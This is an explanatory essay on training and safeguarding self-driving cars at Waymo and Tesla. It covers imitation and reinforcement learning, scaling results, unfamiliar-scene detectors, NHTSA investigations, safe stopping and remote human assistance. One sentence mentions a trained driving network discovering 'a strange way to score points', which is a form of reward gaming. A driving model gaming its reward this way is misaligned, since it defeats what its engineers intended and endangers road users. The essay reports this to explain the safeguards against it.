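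A network can also copy the right action for the wrong reason. The blogger qwagrox, responding to Elluswamy, describes a network that learns to brake when the brake lights ahead come on, although the human drivers it copied were braking for a red traffic light further on. The network would score well on recordings of busy streets, but it might fail to stop when its car reached a red light first, with no brake lights ahead.

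Rare situations have little effect on the training error. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo paper on difficult scenes, reports that such scenes make up less than 0.03 per cent of daily driving. Suppose the share is 0.03 per cent, and a network's path is on average half a metre from the human's in ordinary driving and 10 metres away in difficult scenes. Its overall error is 50.3 centimetres, and matching the human in every difficult scene would reduce that by only 3 millimetres. Engineers can give rare scenes extra weight, but then they have to decide which scenes matter and how much.

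A different fault arises when human drivers handle the same situation in different ways. If half the recorded drivers wait behind a stopped lorry and half pull out two metres to pass it, a network trained to minimise the average squared difference from their paths will pull out one metre and may hit the lorry's corner. Modern networks avoid this by predicting several paths, each with a probability. The car still has to choose one, and the path human drivers most often take is not always the best.

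Drivers also break the law, and a network that copies them will do the same. Engineers can remove illegal driving from the recordings, but a filter that deleted every crossing of a solid line would also delete those where the driver was steering around a puddle. Engineers therefore need to separate justified violations from careless ones, a distinction they had hoped the network would learn from the data.

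### Working out a reward from what drivers chose

Instead of copying actions, engineers can try to infer what the drivers were aiming for. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. The software assumes that drivers usually choose paths with higher rewards, then looks for the reward function that makes their recorded choices most likely. A common version assumes:

probability of a path ∝ exp(reward of the path)

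Suppose drivers behind a stopped lorry can wait or cross a solid line to pass it, and 73 per cent cross when the expected wait is 60 seconds, but only 27 per cent when it is 10 seconds. The penalties that fit these choices are 0.04 points for each second of delay and 1.4 points for crossing the line, so drivers treat crossing the line as equal to 35 seconds of waiting. This figure comes from the drivers' choices, so nobody has to invent it, and the car can apply it to a wait of 40 seconds even if no recording shows one.

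The method cannot infer the size of a penalty if the recorded choices give no evidence of it. If no driver in the data had to choose between waiting and blocking a fire engine, a penalty of 5 points for blocking it fits the recordings as well as a penalty of 5,000. Disagreement between drivers can also lead to wrong inferences. If half of them always cross the line and half never do, 50 per cent cross whatever the delay, and the software infers that drivers care about neither delay nor the line. The inferred reward can also permit illegal driving because drivers in the data did it, not because anyone decided it was acceptable. In the example, it permits crossing a solid line whenever that saves more than 35 seconds.

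### Ratings and practice in simulation

People can also recognise good driving that they could not perform, or that nobody happened to record. Engineers can therefore show raters several possible paths for the same scene and ask which is best. A common formula turns the answers into rewards:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, treats a car's path as a sentence made of small movements. After the initial training, it includes a stage of training on preferences, like the one used for chatbots. If 75 per cent of raters prefer passing a lorry to waiting behind it, passing gets a reward 1.1 points higher. The network then learns to favour paths with higher rewards, even if few human drivers took them.

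Ratings help most with illegal demonstrations, because raters can mark down a rolling stop no matter how many drivers make one. They help less with rare scenes, because someone has to find the scene and generate a good path through it before raters can judge that path. When raters disagree about two paths, the formula gives them similar rewards. That is reasonable if the disagreement is about comfort, but risky if only a minority of raters noticed a child beside a bus.

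Reinforcement learning can come after any of these steps, once a network already drives reasonably well. Because the network practises in simulation from wherever its own actions have taken it, it can learn to recover from its mistakes. Engineers usually also penalise it for moving too far from the behaviour it learned from people, so that it does not discover a strange way to score points:

training score = expected reward − β × (difference from the imitated behaviour)

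With the usual measure of difference, the best policy multiplies the imitated probability of each option by exp(reward ÷ β) and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose a network that imitates people drives past a stopped school bus in 1 per cent of encounters, and engineers deduct 5 points from the reward each time. If β is 1, training can reduce the rate to about one in 15,000. If β is 5, the rate falls only to one in 270. The penalty and β, both chosen by engineers, therefore largely determine how often the car passes the bus, and someone still has to write a reward, with all the difficulties that involves.

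Contradictory demonstrations matter less at this stage, because the reward determines which behaviour the network learns. Rare situations still matter, because the network can practise only what the simulator produces. Waymo uses this kind of training but gives no figures for how much it improves the driving. It also builds the driving network, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, which is efficient but can give all three the same gaps. If that model has never represented a police car weaving across a freeway to hold back traffic, the simulator may not create the scene, and the Critic may not flag the mistake when a car drives round the police car. Complaints from riders and cities can reveal some of these gaps, but only after a car has made the mistake.

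Engineers who train a system on data don't have to write thousands of small priorities, such as how far to move over for a cyclist. The priorities that matter in corner cases are harder to get from data, because people have to choose which recordings to keep, what raters should mark down and what to penalise in simulation.

### More data and larger models

Supporters of learning can reply that larger networks trained on more driving will need less help. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues tested part of this claim at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). Their data covered 447,000 hours, or about 5.6 million miles, of driving by human safety drivers. They trained 84 networks with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Each network received five seconds of a scene and predicted how the Waymo vehicle and the road users around it would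 move over the next 11 seconds.

Baniodeh and colleagues found that error fell smoothly as they used more computation. The best use of ten times as much computation required a network about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many training examples. The best networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers suggest that driving may need more data relative to network size because the less common kinds of driving take many examples to learn.

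The researchers got these results by comparing each prediction with what happened next in a recording, so a bad prediction had no consequences. Such tests, called open-loop, can be misleading. Xu and colleagues point to studies of nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, in which software that only continued the car's past motion scored well without using the camera images.

In a closed-loop test, the network's actions change what follows, so its errors can build up. Baniodeh and colleagues had their networks drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, while others could react to the car. The number of failed scenarios also fell steadily as training computation increased. Several earlier studies had found that good results on recordings did not carry over to closed-loop driving. Baniodeh and colleagues reply that those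 studies compared networks of different designs, whereas theirs changed only the scale.

This is good evidence that scale improves ordinary driving, but weaker evidence about corner cases. A scenario counted as failed if the simulated car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. A network that waited for a school bus could therefore fail because the human had driven past it. To compare equally assertive networks, the researchers also had to set a number for each one that determined how strongly it favoured progress. A company putting a car on the road would have to choose that number too.

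The data also covered only 5.6 million miles, and a situation that arises on average once in 10 million miles has a 57 per cent chance of not appearing in that distance. The networks' error on recordings followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation brings a smaller absolute gain. If each tenfold increase halved the number of failures, a rate invented for illustration, a hundredfold reduction would need about four million times as much computation. The researchers also found signs that the error might be levelling off, though they could not tell whether the cause was the unpredictability of traffic, the limited data or how little detail the networks received about each scene.

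### Difficult scenes and models that reason in words

Averages over ordinary driving hide failures in rare scenes, so Waymo released a set of recordings that concentrates on such scenes. Xu and colleagues collected 4,021 clips of up to 20 seconds, showing scenes such as construction zones, furniture in the road, a flock of birds and a falling scooter. When they tested their automatic search on 6.4 million miles of driving logs, it kept 6,888 miles. Human reviewers then kept about 30 per cent of those, or roughly one mile in every 3,100 of the original logs.

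This is not very rare for a fleet. Cars that drive 2 million miles a week would cover about 650 such miles weekly. The clips therefore represent the more common part of the long tail and provide little information about situations that arise once in 10 million miles. The search also relied partly on labels from Waymo's perception software, so it may have missed scenes in which the software detected nothing unusual.

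Xu and colleagues wanted to reward a network for more than matching the recorded driver. At a chosen moment in a clip, expert raters scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and a network's score depends on how close its path comes to the highly rated ones. A car that drives partly off the road to avoid an emergency can therefore score well, as it should. But the network's path still doesn't change what happens next, and five seconds is too short to reveal some failures. It isn't long enough, for example, to show whether a car stopped behind a lorry is waiting patiently or will block the street for an hour.

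Some researchers hope to handle unfamiliar scenes with vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and produce a path. Many of these models first write out their reasoning, for example that the person with the raised hand is an officer, so the car should ignore the green light. They can draw on knowledge from the internet as well as from driving recordings, which should help where demonstrations are few. Results so far are mixed. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that on Waymo's difficult clips, models without language predicted paths with consistent accuracy, while the performance of those with language varied more.

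Waymo's EMMA belongs to this family. Understanding AI reports that it showed such models can handle complex scenes, such as an officer directing traffic round a crash, much better than older modular systems. But they can misjudge where objects are, and they are slow. A car moving at 20 metres per second that reasons for one second before braking travels 20 metres in that time. Waymo therefore uses its language model only for hints. It had described this arrangement before the May 2026 crash at the junction where officers were directing traffic. No published account covers whether the language model played any part in that crash.

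### How Tesla prepared its software

The most detailed outside account of Tesla's training comes from Reuters (2026), which interviewed nine former data labellers and a former self-driving engineer. Labellers watch video from Tesla's cars, mark good and bad driving and pass problems on to engineers. They described FSD failing to pull over for emergency vehicles, driving into a construction zone and nearly hitting workers, and failing to brake on freeway exits. Five said Tesla had teams working specifically on school buses, and two had seen clips of cars that did not stop for the buses.

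Some former staff also described heavy preparation for particular routes. Before Tesla showed its Cybercab at a film studio in October 2024, employees drove prototypes round the site every night for weeks, and staff spent hundreds of hours labelling kerbs and road markings in the video. Before the Austin taxi service opened in June 2025, Tesla filmed the service area for months and roughly doubled its labelling staff in Utah, to about 300. Labellers marked up the Austin video to help the software with hard cases such as emergency vehicles. One of them said the cars had learned to drive in a restricted zone and that "you can't get creative outside of that."

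Reuters did not see the videos, and labellers saw only the clips that Tesla assigned to them, so these accounts cannot show how often FSD fails. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. Four of the former employees said that safe expansion could take years, and in May Tesla had only about 50 robotaxis in Austin. But its Texas fleet has since grown many times over, and the company also offers driverless rides in Florida. The growth does not show whether preparing a new area has become much easier or Tesla is willing to do a great deal of it.

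Waymo also maps its cities in advance, so the preparation is not in itself a reason to distrust learning, but it does weaken Elon Musk's claim that Tesla has a general solution that needs no such local work. The accounts also show that people at Tesla decided which of the system's behaviors to correct first, although it is supposed to learn its priorities from drivers. Managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts, including one on railway crossings. Five former employees said that clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and managers treated as a low priority. One described a car doing 60 miles per hour in a 25 mph zone.

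Tesla's robotaxis have since been accused of speeding as well. In October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a petition that claims they speed in active school zones, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). The agency put the number of cars concerned at about 1,000 but has not found that the claim is true.

More training did not always make the software better. Former employees told Reuters that each update improved some behaviour and made other behaviour worse. Screens in the Utah office displayed the average distance between human interventions, and one former employee said the figure would "go up and down like the stock market". When a single network handles everything, an adjustment that helps at railway crossings can change how the car behaves at a junction. Waymo's more modular design does not prevent this, since its school bus fault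 also began with an update, but separate parts make it easier for engineers to find the cause of a fault.

### Red lights

Traffic lights should be a good case for learning from data, because drivers demonstrate the right behaviour millions of times a day. NHTSA (2025) nevertheless opened an inquiry on 7 October 2025 into Teslas that broke traffic laws with FSD engaged, including by running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. The inquiry covers about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction on a red light. The agency later counted about 80 cases, 62 of them complaints from drivers, according to EVMagz. The inquiry was still active in May 2026, according to Reuters.

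The reports do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many violations went unreported or how many red lights the cars obeyed. A human was also supposed to supervise every car, and NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough warning to intervene.

Neither NHTSA nor Tesla has published an explanation for why the cars ran red lights. In at least some cases, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven off while the light was still red. It had presumably detected some reason to stop, but the software may have misread the light, followed a signal meant for another lane, or learned from human drivers to move when the cars beside it moved. Training on more recordings of driving might fix one of these faults and make another worse.

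Several of the violations happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. The agency does not describe the fix. Correcting a general fault would help drivers everywhere, but if Tesla trained the network on video of that junction or labelled its lights by hand, a similar junction in another state may still have the problem.

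## Operating limits, unfamiliar situations and safe stops

Neither written rules nor training data can prepare a car for everything, so a company also needs defences for situations that its software handles badly. It can keep its cars away from those situations, build cars that detect when a situation is unfamiliar, and make sure that a car that cannot continue stops somewhere safe.

### Keeping the car away

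The broadest limits on a driverless car are those its operator declares to regulators. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), a filing with California's regulators, sets few. It allows every type of road from freeways to driveways, every speed limit, every hour of the day, and all rain and fog. The only weather it rules out for driverless cars is widespread snow or ice on the road. The other main limit is that the cars must stay within a mapped area, and Waymo tests its cars in each new area before adding it to the map.

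Waymo can set tighter limits than these for some or all of its cars, by area, time of day, road feature or weather. Routing software can enforce most of them. It treats the streets as a network of links, removes any that are off limits at that hour, and looks for the quickest route through the rest. If no route remains, the app declines the trip. This can keep cars off fast roads in flood-prone districts, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood, or away from school bus stops while children are boarding, as Koopman proposed in Austin.

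Weather limits depend on forecasts and official alerts. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Dallas and Houston because forecasters expected severe storms, according to Quartz (2026). KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes a similar pause after a flash flood warning. The cars also collect weather information themselves. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes each car as a mobile weather station that can tell snow, slush and ice from normal road and share what it finds with other cars in the city.

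All this works only for hazards that somebody can identify in time. In May, a Waymo in Atlanta reached a flooded road before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The declared domain includes all rain, so it did not keep the car out. The domain also includes lanes that road crews close without notice and traffic breaks on freeways.

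A company could pause service more readily, but it would also close more often when it didn't need to. Suppose a city has 60 rainy days a year and its streets flood on five of them. Pausing on every rainy day would avoid all five floods but close the service on 55 days without one. If official alerts come on ten days and precede four of the floods, a company that pauses only for alerts would close unnecessarily on just six days, but its cars would be on the street for the fifth flood. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Transport Topics that a pause is the responsible choice in the short term, but that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather".

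Tesla advertises that FSD (Supervised) "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". That leaves the human driver to decide when conditions are too bad to use it.

### How software can notice an unfamiliar scene

A car will still meet some unfamiliar situations, and it then needs to detect that its training may not apply. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection, which means checking whether an input resembles the network's training data. Networks don't do this automatically. A classifier trained to label only cars, cyclists and pedestrians will divide its confidence among those three when given an image of a kangaroo, and may assign 95 per cent to one of them.

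One way to detect unfamiliar situations is to train several networks for the same task and compare their predictions. Suppose five networks predict how far a van will travel in the next two seconds. If they predict 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 metres, the standard deviation is 0.6 metres and the planner can reasonably use the average. If they predict 0, 5, 20, 30 and 40 metres, the average is almost the same, but the standard deviation is 15 metres, which suggests that their training did not determine the answer.

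*Mimir* (2025), a paper on driving software, notes that training and running several networks takes a lot of computing power. A version that needs less, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with random parts switched off. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) applied it to 113,000 simulated drives and sorted them into ten equal groups by how much the network's answers varied. The share of drives that ended in a collision, off the road or unfinished was 1.01 per cent in the group with the least variation and 14.96 per cent in the group with the most. On maps not used in training, the predicted failure rates differed from the actual ones by 1.4 percentage points on average.

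This is good evidence that disagreement rises with difficulty, at least in simulation. But 85 per cent of drives in the most uncertain group succeeded, so a car that stopped whenever its answers varied that much would usually stop unnecessarily. The benefit to driving can also be small. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a planner in the CARLA simulator generated many candidate paths, and a simple rule based on its uncertainty raised the driving score by 1.7 per cent. Networks trained on the same recordings can also agree on a wrong answer, so all five could misjudge the distance of a hopping kangaroo.

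Another method measures how far an object is from anything in the training data. A network converts each object it detects into a list of numbers, called features, and similar objects usually get similar lists. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar objects, describes two ways to measure the distance. The software can store the features of every training object and find how far away the tenth nearest is, for example. Or it can summarise each class of object by its average and spread, then calculate the Mahalanobis distance d:

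d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new object's list of features, μ is the average list for the class, and Σ describes how the features vary together. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations between the object and the class average. The software treats an object as unfamiliar if it is far from every class.

The reliability of these distances depends on the features used to compute them. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested both kinds on surveillance video. When the normal footage and the test footage came from the same dataset, the nearest-neighbour distance ranked an abnormal frame above a normal one about 71 per cent of the time. When the test footage came from a different dataset, the figure was 50.5 per cent, no better than chance, and the Mahalanobis distance did about as badly. The features had captured how particular scenes looked.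 Driving software may have better features, but if they share this weakness, the software could treat a whole new city as abnormal or miss the real abnormalities there.

Conformal prediction instead attaches a margin of error to each prediction. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) sets out the standard recipe. Engineers take n examples that they did not use in training, measure the model's error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If they will accept a miss rate of α, the margin is the error at this position in the list:

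position = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 999 examples and a miss rate of 10 per cent, the margin is the 900th smallest error. If that is 4 metres, a circle with a 4-metre radius around the van's predicted position will contain its true position at least 90 per cent of the time. This guarantee holds for any network, provided the new case could equally well have been one of the examples. Its error is then equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs.

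That assumption fails in unfamiliar scenes. The guarantee also holds only on average. If a fifth of the examples involve turning, a circle that is right 90 per cent of the time overall could be right 97.5 per cent of the time on straight roads and only 60 per cent of the time in turns. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested changes in location and type of driving on the nuScenes recordings, using a simple predictor that assumed constant velocity. Moving from Boston to Singapore made almost no difference, since 90 per cent of errors were below 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. Moving from straight driving to turning required a correction, which brought coverage to 90.5 per cent. The researchers had chosen that change, whereas a car in a corner case has no information about what has changed. A margin of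 24 metres is also too wide to be much use on a city street.

A car can also check its predictions against what happens next. If it predicted that a van would keep going and the van stopped, it records an error, and a run of large errors suggests that something has changed. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) both take this approach. They evaluate a monitor by how long it takes to detect a change and by the average time between false alarms. Waiting for more errors before raising an alarm makes false alarms rarer, but it also delays detection while the car is still moving.

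### Why most alarms would be false

False alarms are a serious problem because truly unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is unfamiliar. A detector catches 99 per cent of these and raises a false alarm in only 0.1 per cent of familiar scenes. In 10 million scenes, it catches 99 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The share of its alarms that are right is:

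99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1 per cent

If each scene lasts ten seconds and 4,000 cars drive for 12 hours a day, the fleet passes through about 17 million scenes daily. The detector would raise roughly 170 correct alarms and 17,000 false ones. If the cars stopped for every alarm, they would block streets all over the city, nearly always for no reason.

To make half the alarms correct, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold. They could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more unfamiliar scenes. Requiring two detectors to agree looks more promising. If the second is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, the 10 million scenes would produce about ten false alarms and 98 correct ones, so 91 per cent of alarms would be correct. In practice the mistakes are often related, because low sun can cause errors in any two detectors that rely on the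 same cameras.

The response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. Slowing down for a few seconds has little downside, so a car can reasonably do it even when 99 alarms in 100 are false, but an emergency stop on a freeway needs much stronger evidence.

The 99 per cent figure is also generous, and nobody could verify it for a real detector because that would require a representative sample of situations nobody has thought of. Engineers instead test with substitutes, such as types of object they deliberately left out of the training data.

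### Whether the cars know when they are lost

Koopman thinks today's cars often fail to recognise a novel situation. In the report The Star reprinted, he called the technology "prone to overconfidence and spectacularly stupid failure" in such situations.

Elliot Slade's ride through a freeway work zone suggests that a self-driving car can fail to detect when it can't handle a situation. He says the car sped up in the closed lane and wove past a truck and workers while police shouted "Stop, Waymo!" If it had detected that it couldn't handle the situation, it would presumably have slowed down. On 4 July, a Waymo drove over a lit firework and kept going, smelling of burning, until it stalled at another junction.

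In other incidents, the software did detect the problem. In San Antonio, it detected the flood, but the car then responded incorrectly. The Waymos that stopped during the December blackout were, if anything, too cautious. The simulated drives also show that software can estimate its own chance of failure quite well when conditions resemble those in its training.

Koopman is clearly right that cars sometimes fail to notice when a situation is unfamiliar, but the public evidence is not enough to determine how often. News reports mostly cover the failures, because a car that slows down and handles something strange is not newsworthy.

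### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Poor visibility should be easier for a car to recognise than a wholly new situation, because engineers know about glare, fog and dust in advance. When Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras cannot see properly and warn the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation into the system in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars, which could end with a recall or no finding of a defect, according to Land Line.

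NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which Tesla's software did not detect that its vision was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla began work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have caused Tesla to report too few crashes.

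In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) made 24 further requests to Tesla. Some concern the trade-off between missed problems and false alarms. The agency asked how often two versions of the detector had been right and wrong, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. It also asked what Tesla had done to reduce unnecessary braking linked to poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the software miss more real problems. In 2024, Tesla changed the on-screen "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Frequent false alarms would be one reason to soften a warning, but drivers can more easily overlook a softer one. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those about the individual crashes and unnecessary braking.

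The agency also asked whether Tesla's public statements were accurate. Musk had written that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and the company had claimed that the system could drive in a whiteout. Drivers who believe these claims have less reason to watch the road in fog, when their attention matters most.

A driver may not notice even a prompt warning. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver told investigators he was asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on, or that poor visibility played any part. A driverless taxi has no driver to warn, so it must detect the problem and respond by itself.

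### Are cameras enough?

Tesla's supporters can accept these findings and still defend relying on cameras alone. Human drivers have no radar and cope with fog by slowing down, and a computer could do the same. Suppose a car responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 65 miles per hour it needs 85 metres to stop. In fog that cuts its view to 50 metres, it could still stop in time if it had slowed to about 48 miles per hour. On this view, Tesla has to improve the software that estimates visibility but doesn't need to add a sensor. Radar can also register obstacles that aren't there, and whenever two sensors disagree the software has to select which reading to use. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new method, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the effect of glare, but as of March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

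It is hard to tell from a camera's images alone when its view is obscured. In an image washed out by dust, a road with a lorry on it can look much like an empty one. If radar detects something 60 metres ahead where the cameras show nothing, the mismatch reveals both the lorry and the problem with the cameras. A car with only cameras has to infer from the image itself that something is missing.

凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying a report by Electrek, describes private messages in which Musk agreed that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available at the time. According to the same article, such radar is now common. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that he has also acknowledged that Tesla's cameras have trouble identifying small animals on dark roads.

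Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has asked for the emails and test records behind it. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. The crashes show that the software Tesla built to recognise poor vision has failed to do so, and a camera-only car depends on such software more than a car with other sensors does. They don't show that Teslas crash more often in fog than other cars, since NHTSA gives no comparable rate.

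### When stopping is dangerous

A car that recognises a problem may still have nowhere safe to stop. Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show how dangerous a stationary car can be on a freeway, though they don't show why either car had stopped. At about 9:25 pm on 6 October, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* reports that a lorry tried to avoid the car, clipped its rear and overturned. The impact pushed the Tesla into a second lorry, and the Tesla's driver died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that just after 3 am on 31 October, a Ford pickup hit another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. The Tesla's driver also died.

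Electrek matched both crashes to reports Tesla filed with NHTSA. In each, Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system was engaged and gave the car's speed as zero. Tesla blacked out the crash description, the software version and whether the car was inside the system's operating area, calling them confidential business information. As a result, readers can't tell from the Florida report whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system.

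Electrek suggests that the Florida car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a known problem with Teslas, or that the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system held the car still. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* notes that carmakers must report a crash if driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, so a report does not prove that the software stopped the car.

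Drivers behind a stopped car have little time to react, whatever the reason for the stop. A driver who approaches at 65 miles per hour, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 114 metres to stop. If the driver first sees the stationary car from 80 metres away, they hit it at about 45 miles per hour.

A large driverless vehicle also has nobody aboard to put out warning triangles when it stops. The driverless-truck company Aurora has asked for an exemption from the rules on warning devices, and Land Line reports that others in the trucking industry oppose the exemption.

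### Choosing where to stop

In its California filing, Waymo states that a car which meets conditions outside its limits can reach a minimal risk condition, but doesn't specify where the car will stop. It could stop in its lane, pull over, or leave the road altogether. A simple comparison is:

risk of a stop = risk on the way there + (risk per minute standing there × minutes until the car moves)

The table uses invented figures for a car on a freeway that will wait 30 minutes for someone to collect it.

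| Where the car stops | Risk on the way | Risk while standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane | almost none | 3% | 3% |
| On the shoulder | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| Off the freeway, two minutes away | 0.4% | almost none | 0.4% |

The shoulder is the best choice here, because the car drives only briefly with a fault and does not stop in traffic. If the car can no longer detect what is beside it, changing lanes might carry a 5 per cent risk, and stopping in its lane becomes the least bad option. The shoulder may also be missing, under water or full of emergency vehicles. Driving to an exit means relying on software that has already had a problem. Slade's Waymo left the freeway only after it had passed the workers.

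On a city street, traffic is slower and a stationary car is less likely to kill anyone, so obstruction becomes the larger concern. A car that stops in a narrow street can hold up an ambulance. Pulling over solves this if there is a free space at the kerb, but when a power cut or a crowd affects a whole district, many cars look for a space at the same time, and those that arrive after the spaces are taken stop in the road.

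## Remote human help and how far it stretches

When a driverless car's software cannot determine what to do, it can send a question to a person in a remote office. A good answer can shorten the car's stop in the road, but only if someone is free to give it.

Much of what the public knows about these helpers comes from Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who asked seven companies 14 questions in February 2026. His office published their replies, including letters from Aurora (2026), Waymo and Tesla.

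### From the car's question to its next move

In an example from Waymo's letter, a car needs help getting back onto the road. The software sends a request, and Waymo's system assigns it to a free helper who has passed a test for that type of question. The one-way delay between the car and the helper's centre is typically 150 milliseconds if the centre is in the United States and 250 milliseconds if it is abroad. The helper looks at the scene and suggests a path, but a cyclist is about to ride through it, so the car waits. When the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the helper suggests merging, and the car merges. The helper then returns to the pool to take the next request from any car in the fleet.

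Waymo says the exchange takes seconds on average. Many requests are simpler than this one, such as checking whether the cabin is empty or clean. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car finds an answer before the helper does.

This is remote assistance, because the car watches for the cyclist and decides whether the suggested path is safe. In remote driving, a remote person does both. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool that lets a helper move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour and fixed steering angles, but has used it only in training. Tesla's helpers can suggest a path, nudge the car forwards or backwards, reboot its systems or, as a last resort, drive it. Tesla says in its letter that they may take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and that the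 system then limits it to 10 miles per hour.

Delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles per hour, a car moves 1.3 metres in that time. In remote assistance, an extra tenth of a second is trivial compared with the seconds a helper needs to study the scene, as long as the car keeps checking for hazards.

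If neither kind of help works, somebody has to go to the car and move it by hand. Companies send their own crews, but police and firefighters often arrive first. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release the controls to a firefighter.

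### What Waymo and Tesla have disclosed

The table summarises the two companies' answers, with some details from the senator's report.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers on duty | About 70 worldwide | No figure |
| Places of work | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Driving licence | Local licence, so not a US one for staff in the Philippines | US licence held for at least three years |
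| Typical one-way delay | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 abroad | No figure |
| Remote driving | Never used on the road | Last resort, up to 10 miles per hour |
| How often cars get help | Withheld | No figure |
| Cars per helper | Withheld | No figure |

Waymo declined to give a ratio of cars to helpers, but its paper *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars and 70 helpers, or about 43 cars per helper. Many of those cars are parked or charging at any moment. The fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, so at an assumed average speed of 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 cars would have been moving at once, or 23 per helper. Nobody could steer 23 cars at once, which supports Waymo's claim that its helpers do not drive them.

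These figures date from February. By September the fleet had passed 3,800 cars, but Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* still cited the figure of 70 helpers. Waymo has not said that it has hired more since February.

The senator's report criticises Waymo for using staff overseas, which no other company in the inquiry does. It argues that distance adds delay and that a foreign licence is no substitute for knowing American road rules. Waymo replies that it trains its overseas staff on local rules, retrains them every six months and gives the most complicated work, which involves crashes, police and towing, to a team based entirely in the United States. The objection about licences is stronger than the one about delay, because a helper who misunderstands a rule can give a bad answer even over a fast connection. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's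 programme and found that it followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but Waymo does not mention any test of whether the staff could cope with a sudden surge in requests.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

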